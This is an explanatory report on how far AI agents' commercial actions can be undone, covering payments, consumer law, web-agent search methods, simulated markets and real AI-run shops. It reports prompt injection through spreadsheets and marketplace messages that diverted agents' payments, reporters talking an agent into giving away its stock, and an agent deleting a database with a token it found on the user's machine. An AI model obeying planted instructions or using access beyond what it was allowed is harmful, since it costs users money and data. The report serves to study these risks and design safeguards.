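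Excel's WEBSERVICE function requests data from a web server, and a formula can build the address from the contents of other cells. Such a formula could send a supplier's confidential costs to whoever runs the server, and deleting the formula afterwards doesn't retrieve them.

An agent might write such a formula because it is following instructions in a file. Anthropic warns that downloaded templates and suppliers' files can contain hidden instructions. In testing, it found cases where these could make Claude for Excel extract sensitive data or change important records if the add-in acted without verification. Anthropic therefore recommends using it only with trusted spreadsheets.

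A macro can send emails, delete files or write to a database, depending on what the computer allows. Running it also clears the undo list, so the owner may lose the ability to undo changes in the workbook at the same time as the macro acts outside it. Claude for Excel doesn't run macros, but an agent that controls the whole computer might.

Once a workbook has been emailed to a client, the sender can correct the original but not the client's copy. Claude for Excel shares its context with Anthropic's Outlook add-in, so one conversation can cover both the workbook and the inbox. An operator who treats spreadsheet work as harmless should check whether the same agent can also send email.

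**Decisions based on the figures.** In June 2003, the Canadian power company TransAlta announced that a cut-and-paste error in an Excel spreadsheet would cost it US$24 million. The spreadsheet had matched bids with the wrong power-transmission contracts in New York, and staff didn't notice when they last sorted and ranked the bids. The company ended up with more contracts than it wanted, at higher prices than it had meant to pay.

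No agent was involved, but an agent could easily make the same mistake. Until TransAlta submitted the bids, anyone with an older copy could have repaired the spreadsheet in minutes. After that, correcting the cells would not have changed the contracts. The shop owner reaches the same point when the new prices go from the workbook to the live shop. The agent can freely edit a copy of the price list, but uploading it should be a separate step, taken after the checks on totals and margins have run.

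## Live commerce: what can be taken back after an order, a payment or a price change

When the shop owner uploads the new price list to the live shop, customers can buy at those prices within seconds. After that, recovering from a mistake usually requires cooperation from someone else, such as a customer, supplier or bank. An agent that buys things for its user also usually needs others to cooperate to undo a mistaken purchase.

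### The stages of a purchase

Suppose an agent orders the wrong laptop. The table shows the usual ways to undo the purchase at each stage. Most of the costs and time limits depend on the shop, the bank and the carrier, but EU law guarantees consumers the 14-day withdrawal period.

| Stage | Way back | Cost | Window | Whose consent? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Browsing | Close the page | None | Any time | Nobody's |
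| Basket | Remove the laptop | None | Until the order | Nobody's |
| Card authorisation (the bank reserves the money) | The shop cancels the order and releases the money | Usually none | Until the shop takes the money or the reservation lapses, often after about a week | The shop's |
| Capture (the shop takes the money) | The shop cancels the order and pays the money back | Often the shop's card fees | Until dispatch | The shop's |
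| Dispatch | The carrier turns the parcel back, or the user refuses it | Postage, sometimes a carrier's fee | Until delivery | The shop's and often the carrier's |
| Delivery | The user sends the laptop back | Return postage and any loss in value | 14 days in the EU; elsewhere it depends on the shop | Nobody's in the EU; elsewhere usually the shop's |
| Return | The user orders the laptop again | Any rise in price | While stock lasts | The shop's |

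EU consumers can also withdraw before the laptop arrives, without the shop's consent.

Authorisation is the last stage of a payment that the user can usually reverse at no cost to anyone, because the bank has reserved the money but not yet paid it. Many shops take the money only when they dispatch the goods, which gives the user a few hours or days to catch a mistake. The reservation can still leave the user short of money in the meantime.

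A user who paid by card can also ask the bank for a chargeback. According to *The Next AI Frontier*, an overview by the US law firm Davis Wright Tremaine, the bank that issued the card repays the cardholder and recovers the money from the shop's bank, which recovers it from the shop. The shop can keep the money if it proves that the cardholder properly authorised the purchase. Card networks typically allow about 120 days for a dispute, so a chargeback may still be possible long after the return period has ended. But the user needs a recognised reason for the dispute, and the fact that an agent bought the wrong model may not qualify.

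### A laptop, a flight and a bank transfer

The same €1,000 can be easy or almost impossible to recover, depending on what the agent spent it on.

| €1,000 spent on | Loss if the user notices the same day | Loss if the user notices after two months |
|---|---|---|
| A returnable laptop | At most €15 for return postage | About €300, if the user resells it for €700 |
| A non-refundable flight | Nothing if the airline allows free cancellation for 24 hours, otherwise up to €1,000 | Up to €1,000 |
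| An instant bank transfer | Nothing if the recipient sends it back, otherwise €1,000 | The same, but the recipient is more likely to have spent it |

The laptop figures assume that the user lives in the EU. The Consumer Rights Directive (EUR-Lex, 2022) requires the shop to refund the price and the cost of standard delivery. If the agent chose express delivery, the user loses the difference. The user also has to pay for any value the laptop lost through handling beyond what was needed to check what it is and whether it works.

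The directive's right of withdrawal does not cover passenger transport, so a European who books the wrong flight depends on the airline's terms. US rules require airlines either to hold a reservation for 24 hours without payment or to allow free cancellation for 24 hours, as long as the customer books at least a week before departure. These rules do not apply to online travel agencies, so whether the user has time to undo a booking can depend on which website the agent uses.

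An instant transfer in euros arrives within about ten seconds. The sender's bank can ask for the money back, but generally gets it only if the recipient agrees. A supplier who wants to keep the shop's business will probably agree, but a stranger may not reply.

Suppose 2% of the agent's orders are wrong, and the user notices every mistake after three days. Mistakes then cost an average of 30 cents per laptop order, €20 per flight booking and, if half of all recipients return the money, €10 per transfer. To reduce the average for flights to 30 cents, the agent could make only one mistake in about 3,300 bookings. If the airline allows cancellation, it would be much easier for the user to check each booking on the day the agent makes it.

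### When the agent is selling

The shop owner can reset almost anything in the shop's own system. The table shows what remains afterwards.

| Mistake | What the shop can reset | What remains | Whose consent does a full correction need? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A wrong price | The price on the page | Orders at the wrong price, lost sales, competitors' reactions | Each customer's, and the competitors' |
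| An offer sent to the wrong customer | The offer, if the customer hasn't accepted it | A customer who knows the price and may have made plans | The customer's, after acceptance |
| A refund to the wrong customer | The entry in the shop's accounts | Money in the customer's account | The customer's |
| A cancelled order | The order's status | A customer who may have bought elsewhere | The customer's |

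Suppose the agent prices an €80 lamp at €8, and 40 customers each order one before the owner resets the price. If the shop honours the orders, it gives up 40 × €72, or €2,880. If it cancels them, it has to return 40 payments, and some customers may insist on their lamps. Whether they can get them depends on the country's contract law and the shop's terms, for example on whether the contract begins with the order or the dispatch, and on whether the customers must have realised the price was a mistake. The shop could also cancel and send each customer a €10 voucher, which would cost up to €400 and still leave some customers annoyed.

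This happened on a large scale in December 2014, when a fault in RepricerExpress, a program that adjusted sellers' prices on Amazon, cut the prices of many products to one penny for about an hour. Amazon cancelled most of the orders, but some goods had already shipped.

A price that is too high can be harder to put right than one that is too low. If the agent mistakenly prices a lamp at €800, the shop gets no orders, so it has no record of the customers who saw the price and bought a lamp elsewhere. Even a complete log of old prices doesn't identify them, so the shop can't fully undo the mistake.

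Competitors react too, often automatically. If another shop's program matches the €8 lamp, that shop also loses money, and the first shop's owner cannot reset its price. In 2011, the biologist Michael Eisen noticed that two booksellers on Amazon were each calculating their price from the other's, which had pushed the price of a book about flies above $23 million. An agent that reads competitors' prices may also see the matched €8 price and take its own mistake as evidence that lamps have become cheap.

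Offers and promises become hard to withdraw once a customer relies on them. In many legal systems, a shop can revoke an offer until the customer accepts it. One exception is in the US, where a merchant who promises in a signed document to keep an offer to buy or sell goods open can be bound by that promise for up to three months. A chatbot's statements can also cost the seller money. In 2024, a Canadian tribunal ordered Air Canada to compensate a passenger who bought a ticket after its chatbot wrongly told him he could claim a bereavement discount after the flight.

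A refund can be hard to take back, even though it looks like a way of undoing something. If the agent refunds €200 to the wrong customer, the shop generally can't charge the card again without the customer's agreement, so it has to ask for the money back. An operator should therefore classify a refund as a payment.

### US law on payments: did the agent have authority?

In the US, whether a user can get the money back from the bank depends largely on whether the agent had authority to spend it.

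Regulation E covers electronic transfers from consumers' bank accounts, including debit card payments. The US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's *§ 1005.2 Definitions* defines a transfer as unauthorised if someone other than the consumer initiated it without actual authority and the consumer received no benefit from it. A consumer who gives someone access to the account is "fully liable" if that person exceeds the permission, until the consumer tells the bank that the person may no longer make transfers.

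In an example on BankersOnline, an advice site for bank staff, a woman gave her daughter her card details to pay legal fees and nothing else. The daughter also used them to pay for her boyfriend's release from jail. The site answered that, under Regulation E, the bank was not liable for that payment.

The official comment mentions family members and co-workers, but not software. The regulation defines a "person" as a human being or an organisation, and an AI agent is neither. One could argue that the consumer made the transfer using the agent as a tool, or that the company running the agent made it with access the consumer provided. The consumer would probably have to pay in either case. PYMNTS's *AI Agents Can Move Money, But They Can’t Pay for Their Mistakes* (2026) points out that US law cannot hold an agent legally responsible, so the consumer could not recover anything from it either.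 Whether the consumer would have to pay is less clear if a criminal tricks the agent into making the transfer, because transfers by someone who obtained access through fraud count as unauthorised.

Credit cards come under Regulation Z, which limits a cardholder's liability for unauthorised use to $50. But under the CFPB's *§ 1026.12 Special credit card provisions*, use also counts as authorised if the spender has implied or apparent authority. Apparent authority means, roughly, that the cardholder has given others good reason to believe the spender may use the card. As with debit cards, a cardholder who lets someone use the card is liable if that person overspends, unless the cardholder has already told the card company that the permission is withdrawn. Telling an agent to stop therefore doesn't end the user's liability, so the user should also notify the bank or card company.

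Credit cards do give consumers an additional way to dispute what they bought. If the shop won't resolve a complaint, the cardholder can raise it against the card company and withhold payment. This right has several limits:

- The cardholder must have tried to settle the matter with the shop.
- The purchase must have cost more than $50 and taken place in the cardholder's home state or within 100 miles of the cardholder's address. Where an online purchase takes place depends on state or other law.
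- The cardholder can withhold only what is still owing on the purchase. Someone who has already paid off $400 of a $1,000 laptop can withhold at most $600.
- The complaint must be one that the cardholder could have made against the shop. If the shop delivered exactly the laptop that the agent ordered, there may be no such complaint.

Consumers can also dispute a credit card charge for goods that they did not accept or that did not arrive as agreed. They have 60 days from the first statement showing the charge. Goodwin, another US law firm, expects in its overview *Authorizing Agentic Payments* that some people will stretch this rule to cover agent purchases they simply dislike. The card company would credit their accounts after an investigation, and in practice the shop would bear the loss.

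A business has less protection when it pays from its bank account. Goodwin explains that a bank and a business customer can agree on a security procedure. If the procedure is commercially reasonable and the bank follows it in good faith, the customer generally has to accept the payment even if nobody authorised it. So if an agent with the shop's banking credentials passes the agreed checks and sends $20,000 to the wrong supplier, the shop will probably have no claim against the bank.

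### US law on errors made with electronic agents

Nearly every US state has adopted the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act (UETA), a model law from 1999. Section 10 lets people avoid the legal effect of some mistakes they make while dealing with someone else's "electronic agent", a program that acts without a person reviewing each step.

Suppose a customer wants 100 screws but types 1,000 into a shop's automatic ordering system. The customer can avoid the larger order only if the system gave no opportunity to prevent or correct the mistake. The customer must also tell the shop promptly after discovering the mistake, follow its reasonable instructions for returning or destroying the goods, and not have used or benefited from them. The benefit condition rules out many digital purchases. For example, someone who orders a market report by mistake has benefited just by having access to the information,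 even if they delete the file.

The rule covers only human errors, so it does little for a user whose own agent makes the mistake. The drafters' official comments treat a program's mistake as a system error. They also attribute a program's actions to the person who uses it, and give the example of a computer that orders goods automatically when stock runs low.

A user may still be able to undo an agent's mistake if both sides had agreed on a procedure for detecting errors. Suppose the shop owner's agent orders 1,000 lamps instead of 100. The supplier had agreed to query any order above 500 but failed to, while the owner kept to the agreement. The owner can undo the order because the supplier would have caught the error by following the procedure. Without such an agreement, the outcome depends on the contract and the general law of mistake, and it is hard to predict and expensive to test in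 court.

Shops that sell through an agent have a good reason to show customers a confirmation screen. If a shop offers a screen that lets customers catch their own mistakes, they can't use the Section 10 rule to get out of the order. The shop can't get the same result by excluding the rule in its terms.

### The EU right of withdrawal

European consumers can withdraw from most online purchases without giving a reason, so it doesn't matter whether the agent exceeded its authority. They have 14 days from receiving the goods or, for services, from concluding the contract. They must send the goods back within 14 days of withdrawing, and usually pay the return postage. The shop must refund the money within 14 days of hearing about the withdrawal, but may wait until the goods arrive or the consumer proves they have been sent. If the shop never informed the consumer of the right to withdraw, the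 withdrawal period lasts up to 12 months longer.

The directive lists exceptions, and an agent could easily order something that falls under one of them:

- goods made to order or clearly personalised, such as a laptop with an engraved name
- goods that spoil quickly, such as flowers
- sealed goods that are unsuitable for return for health or hygiene reasons, once the consumer has opened them
- hotel rooms, hire cars, catering and leisure activities for a particular date
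- goods and services whose price follows the financial markets
- downloads, if the consumer agreed to immediate access and acknowledged losing the right

The exception for downloads depends on a checkbox, so an agent that ticks every box needed to complete an order may give up the user's only way to reverse the purchase. It seems unsettled whether software can give this consent for a consumer. A shop must also make sure that consumers explicitly acknowledge their obligation to pay, and a consumer is not bound by the order if the shop fails to do so. The directive was written for people pressing a button, and it is unclear what counts as an acknowledgement when an agent orders directly through the shop's programming interface.

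De Smedt of the law firm Loyens & Loeff confirms that traders who sell to consumers online have had to provide an online withdrawal function since 19 June 2026. Under the text reproduced in EU Monitor's *Legal provisions of COM(2022)204*, the function must be easy to find throughout the withdrawal period and labelled "withdraw from contract here" or something equally clear. The consumer enters or confirms a name, the contract and a contact address, then presses a second button to confirm. The shop must send an acknowledgement with the date and time.

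The withdrawal function makes withdrawing easier, and the acknowledgement helps consumers, who have to prove that they withdrew. The function doesn't extend the right of withdrawal to flights or engraved laptops. ECC Finland's *Requirement for online stores to offer a statutory withdrawal function* notes that consumers can still withdraw in other ways, such as by email.

A shopping agent may also be able to use the function to return a mistaken order as soon as it notices the error. But withdrawing ends the contract, so if the agent withdraws from an order the user wanted to keep, the product may have sold out or become more expensive by the time the user tries to reorder it. The two-step design gives a careless person a chance to catch this mistake, but it helps less if an agent presses both buttons in half a second.

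Only consumers have this right, so a shop owner can't use it to cancel an agent's order for too much stock or to withdraw from a sale made at the wrong price.

### Who pays for an agent's mistake in 2026

In the US, when an agent buys the wrong thing, the user is the first to bear the loss. Kiplinger's *Who Pays When AI Orders Something You Don't Want?*, from November 2026, compares the agent to a person the user has given a credit card, whose purchases the bank considers authorised even when they are mistakes. The user can then try to recover the money from the shop, through a return or a dispute, or from the company that provides the agent.

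In April 2026, American Express promised to protect eligible customers from charges caused by registered AI agents' errors. According to American Express' *The next generation of commerce*, the protection applies to its US credit cards. The agent must send American Express a record, authenticated by the customer, of what the customer wanted. The customer must first try to return the purchase, if possible. American Express would then cover the full amount and other reasonable charges that result directly from the error.

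The promise covers only purchases that deviate from the recorded request, such as a flight on Sunday when the customer asked for Saturday. American Express may reject a claim if the request was subjective, and gives "best" and "really nice" as examples. It can also change the terms at any time. In spring 2026, the company still described the protection as a future offering, with full terms to follow. By November, Kiplinger reported that American Express was the only card provider offering such protection.

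Many mistakes would fall outside the promise because the agent did what the customer asked. Goodwin describes an agent that books a connecting flight matching every instruction, but leaves the customer one hour to clear customs and check in the bags again. The customer could argue that a usable ticket was an obvious condition, but the outcome of a claim against the agent's provider would depend on what the customer said, what the agent understood and what records exist. Wagman (2026) argues in *Your AI agent has a wallet. Who answers for its decisions?* that permission to spend does not include permission to judge. But an agent has to use some judgement, since no customer can list every condition in advance.

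When a card payment is disputed, the shop tends to bear the loss. According to Goodwin, large shops can use contracts to pass this risk to the company that runs the agent, but small ones usually lack the bargaining power. A shop with too many chargebacks may face penalties or lose its ability to accept cards. Davis Wright Tremaine expects some shops to respond by blocking agents, at least until they have a reliable way to prove that the customer authorised a purchase. Signed purchase instructions are one attempt to provide that proof.

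Shops may also pay for mistakes that aren't legally theirs. The consultant Matt Maher told a conference that if an agent bought him an unwanted blazer from Gap, he would still complain to Gap and expect a refund (Kahn, 2026, *AI shopping agents are coming. No one is ready for them*). A shop may well give the refund to keep a loyal customer.

The main unsettled question is whether the user or the agent's provider should pay when the agent exceeds its instructions. Another speaker at the conference, Courtney Robinson of the financial data company Akoya, said companies were negotiating this case by case, without a common standard. In November, a New York enforcement attorney argued that AI providers should bear these losses, according to PYMNTS's *Panel Weighs Who Pays When AI Agents Exceed Consumers’ Instructions* (2026). A good argument for this is that the provider can improve the agent and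 spread the losses over many customers, whereas a user can do little except write clearer instructions. But a provider that pays for every disappointing purchase would invite false claims, and might let its agents buy only from shops that accept returns.

Relatively few purchases have tested these arrangements so far. Fortune (2026) reported in April that people had made only limited use of agents to buy things. Nilson Report's *Amex to Protect Cardholders Against AI Agent Errors* noted that cardholders still had to approve each payment. Approval gives users a chance to catch mistakes, but also makes it harder for them to argue later that they didn't authorise the purchase.

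### Do refunds already make commerce reversible?

One might object that shops and banks have long used returns, refunds and chargebacks to correct customers' everyday ordering mistakes, and that an agent's mistakes would be no more serious.

This is largely correct for a single buyer of returnable goods. The user who returns the €1,000 laptop loses €15, but the shop loses money too. Suppose it paid €10 for the original delivery, can't recover €15 in card fees, and has to sell the opened laptop for €75 less. The return then costs the shop €100. If the shop normally earns €50 on a laptop, it needs two more sales to make up for the mistake.

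A chargeback can shift even more of the loss to the shop. If the bank sides with a customer who has damaged the laptop or never sends it back, the shop may lose both the money and the goods. The bank's records show a payment and an equal repayment, but not the shop's loss.

A refund for a laptop comes too late for a student who needed the machine for an exam, and the shop still has the student's name and address after the return.

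These costs matter more with agents because agents can order and return goods with hardly any effort. A person would hesitate to order five laptops to compare them if it meant packing four parcels afterwards. An agent told to find the best laptop might order all five, since returning four costs its user only €60. On the figures above, those returns cost the shops €400. An operator working out how much trial and error is affordable should include both amounts.

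## Letting an agent explore a shop without committing to anything

An agent can compare five laptops without ordering any of them by reading the product pages, adding each laptop to a basket to see the delivery charge, and comparing the totals. But on most websites a single click is enough to place an order, and an agent that works by trying things and going back can easily make that click by mistake.

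### Why going back works on a copy and fails on a live site

Web agents often click the wrong thing, and tree search lets them try again. On each page, the agent takes the most promising of several possible actions, and it returns to an earlier page if that path leads nowhere.

The difficult part of exploring a shop is returning to a page the agent has already visited. *WebOperator* (Dihan, Hashem and colleagues, 2025) explains that earlier methods reset the website to its starting state and replayed every action up to the page the agent wanted. This works on a replica because whoever runs it can reset it. WebArena, a standard test for web agents, consists of working replicas of a shop, a forum, a code-hosting site and other sites.

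A visitor can't reset a live shop. If the agent orders a laptop on one path and then tries another, the order still exists. Replaying a path that includes "Place order" produces a second order, much like the duplicate payments after a rollback. Other people also use the site, so a laptop may have sold out by the time the agent returns to its page.

Some earlier methods also judged an action by carrying it out and scoring the result. In a live shop, an agent using such a method would have to buy a laptop before it could judge the purchase.

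### How WebOperator searches

WebOperator, which Dihan and colleagues released in December 2025, separates two kinds of state. Temporary state is what the browser currently shows, such as open tabs, the scroll position and a half-completed form. Persistent state includes the data on the website's server, along with cookies and other data the browser stores. WebOperator classifies an action as safe if it changes only temporary state and destructive if it changes persistent state. Saving a new address therefore counts as destructive, as does deleting an account.

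The search then works as follows:

1. A language model suggests up to three actions for the current page. The system rejects impossible ones, such as clicking a disabled button, and merges duplicates.
2. The model scores each action by how much it would advance the task, without carrying it out.
3. Simple rules flag actions that might be destructive. Clicking a button is suspect unless its label suggests otherwise, as "search" or "back" does. Pressing Enter in a form is suspect too, while clicking a link counts as safe.
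4. The agent prefers safe actions early on and postpones destructive ones. If too many actions are waiting, it keeps only the destructive one with the highest score.
5. To go back, the agent opens a second tab, loads the nearest earlier page that has a stable address, and repeats the few steps after it. If the page no longer matches the saved version, the agent closes the tab and gives up on that path.
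6. After each action, the system checks which requests the browser sent. A GET request normally reads data. POST, PUT, PATCH and DELETE requests normally write or delete it.
7. If the action was destructive, the system discards all earlier pages and starts a new search from the current one.

The last step, the restart, doesn't undo anything. If the agent has ordered the wrong laptop, restarting only makes it take that order into account when it plans.

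### What the tests show

With GPT-4o, WebOperator completed 54.6% of WebArena's 812 tasks. The best earlier tree-search system in the comparison completed 37.2% with the same model. WebOperator could take up to 20 steps per task, and with only 5 steps it completed 24.4%. These figures don't measure how much harm it avoided.

Dihan and colleagues also added the components one at a time on a subset of 155 tasks.

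| Version of the agent | Tasks completed |
|---|---|
| Several suggested actions per step, no tree search | 85 (54.8%) |
| With plain tree search | 80 (51.6%) |
| With handling of destructive actions, and checkpoints | 80 (51.6%) |
| With the rule for choosing the next action | 91 (58.7%) |
| With trial returns in a second tab | 93 (60.0%) |

Plain tree search made the agent slightly worse, even on replicas. Handling destructive actions didn't change the total number of completed tasks, although the agent completed four more forum tasks and four fewer map tasks. The map site is read-only, so the loss there probably came from the checkpoints or from chance. The large gain came with the selection rule. That rule postpones destructive actions, but it also decides when to stop and which safe action to try first, so the experiment doesn't isolate the benefit of postponing.

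WebOperator also completed 63.6% of 129 tasks on real websites, compared with 48.8% for another agent. Only one of these tasks was on Amazon and two were on Booking, so the result is weak evidence about live commerce.

### Are reads safe and writes risky?

The check in step 6 relies on developers following the convention of using GET only for requests that don't change anything, but nothing forces them to.

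Adding a laptop to a basket usually sends a POST request, so the rule treats it as destructive, even though the agent can remove the laptop with one click. An agent that uses baskets to compare five laptops would restart its search after adding each one and lose the pages it had planned to return to. The earlier warnings in step 3 are even less precise, since the check after execution confirmed only about 37% of them.

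A stock reservation is harder to classify. Suppose a ticket site holds a concert seat for ten minutes once it is in a basket. If the site uses POST, the rule correctly flags a change but doesn't account for the time limit. The hold will lapse by itself, so the agent's user loses nothing. Until then, other people can't buy the seat, and an agent that compares twenty seats this way could block all of them. If the site starts the hold when someone opens the checkout page, the request may be a GET, and the rule would miss the hold.

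The rule fails most seriously on links that take effect as soon as they open, such as one that unsubscribes the user from a mailing list. Clicking a link counts as safe before the action, and the resulting GET request counts as safe afterwards, so neither check catches the problem. WebOperator may trigger such a link without choosing to follow it, because it sometimes loads an address in a background tab to check that the page exists. Email security programs that open every link have unsubscribed people in the same way, which is why the 2017 standard for one-click unsubscribing uses POST. Links that confirm a booking or accept a quote can cause more damage.

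The advance rules also treat every action as safe if the user isn't logged in, although many shops accept orders from guests. The later check would detect the POST request, but only after the shop had received the order. The second tab isn't a sandbox either, because it shares the first tab's login and usually its basket.

Request types are still a useful fallback on an unfamiliar site. For a shop the agent visits regularly, it is safer to list each action and its class, with "add to basket" in R1 and "place order" in R2 or higher.

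### Other ways to find out first

The available methods depend on whether the agent is buying or selling. A seller can copy its own shop, but a buyer's agent can't put someone else's shop into test mode.

| Method | Who can use it | What it can reveal | What it can't reveal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replica shop | Seller | Whether the agent uses the shop's tools correctly | How customers, suppliers and banks will react |
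| Payment test mode | Seller | Whether the checkout handles accepted, declined and refunded payments | Whether a real bank will approve a payment |
| Predicting the response with a model | Both | The likely result of a click, without clicking | Facts that only the server has, such as the remaining stock |
| Basket or hold | Buyer | The full price with delivery, and current availability | Whether the payment will succeed and the product will suit the user |
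| Small live trial | Both | What real people and companies do | Rare problems and slow effects |

A payment test mode fakes only the payment. If the rest of the shop is live, a test order can still reduce the stock count, send a confirmation email and cause the warehouse to pack a parcel. The seller should therefore combine test mode with a replica of the shop.

A wrong prediction of a page's response does no harm if nobody acts on it. Dihan and colleagues mention InferAct, a system in which a second language model simulates the effects of actions and warns the user about risky ones. A model can easily predict that "Place order" leads to a charge, but it has no way to tell that a particular shop ships within five minutes and refuses cancellations unless that information is on the page.

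A small live trial limits the damage, but a clean result is weak evidence, because a fault that affects one order in 100 can easily fail to appear in 50 orders.

Sellers can also test changes on simulated customers. *SimGym* (Li, Malik and colleagues, 2026) compared predictions from such simulations with the results of real experiments at 50 shops on an e-commerce platform. Each shop had shown some customers its old design and others a new one. The researchers, who work at the e-commerce company Shopify, used each shop's browsing records to create 600 simulated shoppers who differed in traits such as price sensitivity. These agents visited both designs in a real browser and decided what to put in the basket.

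In 77% of cases, the simulation correctly predicted whether the new design would lead more or fewer shoppers to add something to the basket. With only 50 shops, the true figure could plausibly be from 66% to 87%. The correlation between the predicted and actual changes was 0.55, so the predictions accounted for about 30% of the variation between shops. A simulation took about five minutes per shop, whereas a live experiment often takes weeks. When the researchers removed the shoppers' individual habits, accuracy fell to 44%, no better than chance.

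A shop could use this method to discard the weakest designs before showing the rest to customers, although it would still choose the wrong design about one time in four. These results don't support testing prices in simulation, because Li and colleagues excluded experiments that overlapped with price changes. They also measured additions to baskets, not purchases or returns.

### Agents trading in simulated markets

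Simulation can also show how agents trade with each other. *Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025) describes a market that Microsoft built for this purpose. In its larger version, 100 agents shop on behalf of customers and 300 represent businesses, either Mexican restaurants or contractors. The customers, menus and prices are synthetic. A customer's agent can search, ask questions, receive offers and pay.

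The score for each purchase is:

value of a fully met request − price paid

A correct order is worth twice the average price of the requested items. If the dishes cost $20 on average, a correct order for $18 scores 40 − 18 = 22. An $18 order that is missing a dish, or that comes from a restaurant without the requested parking, is worth nothing and scores −18.

When the search tool returned the three businesses that matched best, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash came close to the best possible score. With an ordinary search tool, increasing the number of results from 3 to 100 lowered the total score by 4% for GPT-4o, 44% for GPT-5 with minimal reasoning, and 65% for Claude Sonnet 4. Most models contacted only a few businesses, however many they could choose from.

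The agents also tended to accept the first offer they received. In a test with three offers, they chose the first in 60–100% of cases, and most models almost never chose the third. They could have waited for the other offers without penalty in this market, so making exploration safe doesn't guarantee that an agent will explore. An operator could make the agent collect several offers before the payment tool becomes available.

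Some businesses in the experiments tried to manipulate the agents with invented awards, fake reviews, false warnings about competitors or hidden instructions. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was almost immune, but GPT-4o and two smaller models were vulnerable, and hidden instructions often diverted all their payments to the dishonest business. All these models date from 2025 or earlier, so current ones may do better.

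The market had no deliveries or refunds, and the agents didn't learn from previous purchases. It could therefore show how an agent came to make a bad payment, but not what happened afterwards.

*BazaarBench* (2026) describes a simulated resale market in which 100 agents buy and sell for 30 simulated days. Their goods come from a public eBay sample of 20,367 items priced from $1 to $5,000. The researchers then copy the market on day 30 and run each copy for seven more days, with 20 agents using the model being tested and the other 80 keeping the original one. Each tested model therefore starts with the same goods, promises and past deals, which would be impossible in a live market because day 30 happens only once. The platform also records each item's true condition, so researchers can check a seller agent's description without waiting for a buyer to complain.

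### Agents trading with real people

Anthropic and Andon Labs, a company that tests AI agents in real businesses, started with a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office. An agent called Claudius chose the products, found suppliers, set prices and talked to customers. In the first phase, which ran on Claude Sonnet 3.7, Claudius lost money and sold tungsten cubes far below cost, and Anthropic concluded that it would not hire the agent.

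Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) reports on a second phase with newer models and better tools. The shop expanded to New York and London, and weeks with a negative profit margin largely disappeared. One of the most effective changes was to make the agent, Claudius, research prices and delivery times before answering a customer. Claudius could also see what each item had cost and collect payment from customers before ordering. It could browse suppliers' websites but had no access to a payment interface, so a human had to be involved in every purchase.

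A second agent, acting as chief executive, helped less. Discounts fell by about 80%, but refunds tripled and store credits doubled. The chief executive approved requests for lenient treatment about eight times as often as it refused them. Anthropic noted that the chief executive ran on the same model as Claudius and shared many of its blind spots.

Even without access to payments, Claudius could commit the business just by sending a message. It and the chief executive were ready to agree to sell an employee 400 pounds of onions at a fixed future price, until a colleague pointed out that a 1958 US law bans such contracts. Claudius also tried to hire an employee as a security guard for $10 an hour, which is below California's minimum wage. An operator who blocks the payment tool should also decide what the agent may promise in a chat.

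Wall Street Journal reporters persuaded the agent to give away its entire stock when Anthropic let them test the system, according to Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026).

Later results are mixed. In June 2026, Andon Labs' co-founder Lukas Petersson told Fortune that, after a year, he didn't think humans could run Anthropic's vending machine much better. PYMNTS's *Andon Labs Handed an AI a Café and Business Boomed* (2026) describes a promising start for an AI-run café in Stockholm. But Slashdot reported that in September a visitor to the company's AI-run shop in San Francisco found no customers and nothing useful to buy.

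Andon Labs' *Make Me a Million-Bench*, in which AI agents start real businesses with their own ideas, gives a broader sample. By early December 2026, it listed 15 businesses with 12 sales between them. Ten had sold nothing, and all 15 had lost money, $2,742 in total. Some may have needed more time.

Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) combined real and hypothetical trades. Claude interviewed 69 employees about what they wanted to buy and sell, and each received an agent with a $100 budget. The agents then traded in four parallel markets without consulting anyone. The employees didn't learn which market was real until the end, and they exchanged goods only for the deals made there. The real market produced 186 deals worth just over $4,000.

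In two of the markets, some employees had a weaker model, Claude Haiku 4.5, instead of Claude Opus 4.5. For the same item, Opus got $2.68 more as a seller and paid $2.45 less as a buyer, a sizeable difference when the median price was $12. Opus sold a broken bicycle for $65, while Haiku got $38 for it. Yet people rated the deals as equally fair, averaging 4.05 for Opus and 4.06 for Haiku on a scale where 4 was perfectly fair. A generous return policy would not have helped the people with the weaker agent, because they had no reason to use it.

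### Which failures needed real customers?

A simulation can reveal mistakes that depend mainly on the agent and its records, such as selling below cost. Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2* describes a test where an agent runs a simulated vending business for a year and has to deal with dishonest suppliers and late deliveries. Such a test could have exposed the losses on tungsten cubes before anyone bought one.

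A long simulation with a simulated employee might also have revealed a memory failure at the San Francisco shop in August 2026, without putting anyone's job at risk. *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker* (Stan, 2026) reports that the shop's agent, Luna, dismissed an employee who had been late for 17 of 23 shifts. Luna had forgotten the policy it had written and needed a reminder.

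The onion contract is different, because a simulation would have included it only if its designers had known about the law. Manipulation is similar, because Bansal and colleagues wrote their deceptive messages in advance, while the reporters could watch a trick fail and invent another. People trying to cheat the agent are therefore a better test than scripted customers, and they don't have to be members of the public. Anthropic's staff spent months looking for weaknesses in a shop with very little stock to lose.

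Other failures depended on facts about real people that nobody had given the agent. In *Project Deal*, one employee's agent bought him a snowboard identical to the one he already owned. The interviews lasted less than ten minutes, and a longer one might have prevented the purchase. A simulation would have reproduced this problem only if someone had included the first snowboard in the simulated customer's profile.

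Demand is the hardest thing to simulate, because the simulation's designers have to assume how many people want a product. One business in *Make Me a Million-Bench* sells same-day funeral programmes and had made two sales. No replica or payment test mode could have predicted that number. In this case, a small live trial was the right way to find out, although the business lost $503, the most of any of the 15.

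## Setting permissions according to reversibility

A permission policy sets which of an agent's actions run automatically, which wait, which need a person's approval and which are forbidden. Approval is the best-known of these controls, but an operator should settle other questions first, including what the agent can access and which actions are easy to undo. An agent can't misuse access it doesn't have, and nobody needs to approve an action that can be undone with almost no effort or expense.

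### From a list of tools to a rule for each action

The operator starts by listing everything the agent can reach, which is often more than anyone intended. The list should include files, stored passwords, internet addresses, other agents and any account that is logged in on the same computer. The PocketOS agent, for example, deleted the database with a token it had found on the user's machine. An agent that controls a browser can do whatever the logged-in user can do there.

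A sandbox may shorten this list less than the operator expects. Anthropic explains that Claude Code's sandbox is off by default and covers only shell commands, so the MCP servers that connect the agent to email or a shop run outside it. If the sandbox can't start, Claude Code runs the commands without it unless the operator has changed a setting. IMDA recommends trying forbidden actions before deployment to check that the restrictions work.

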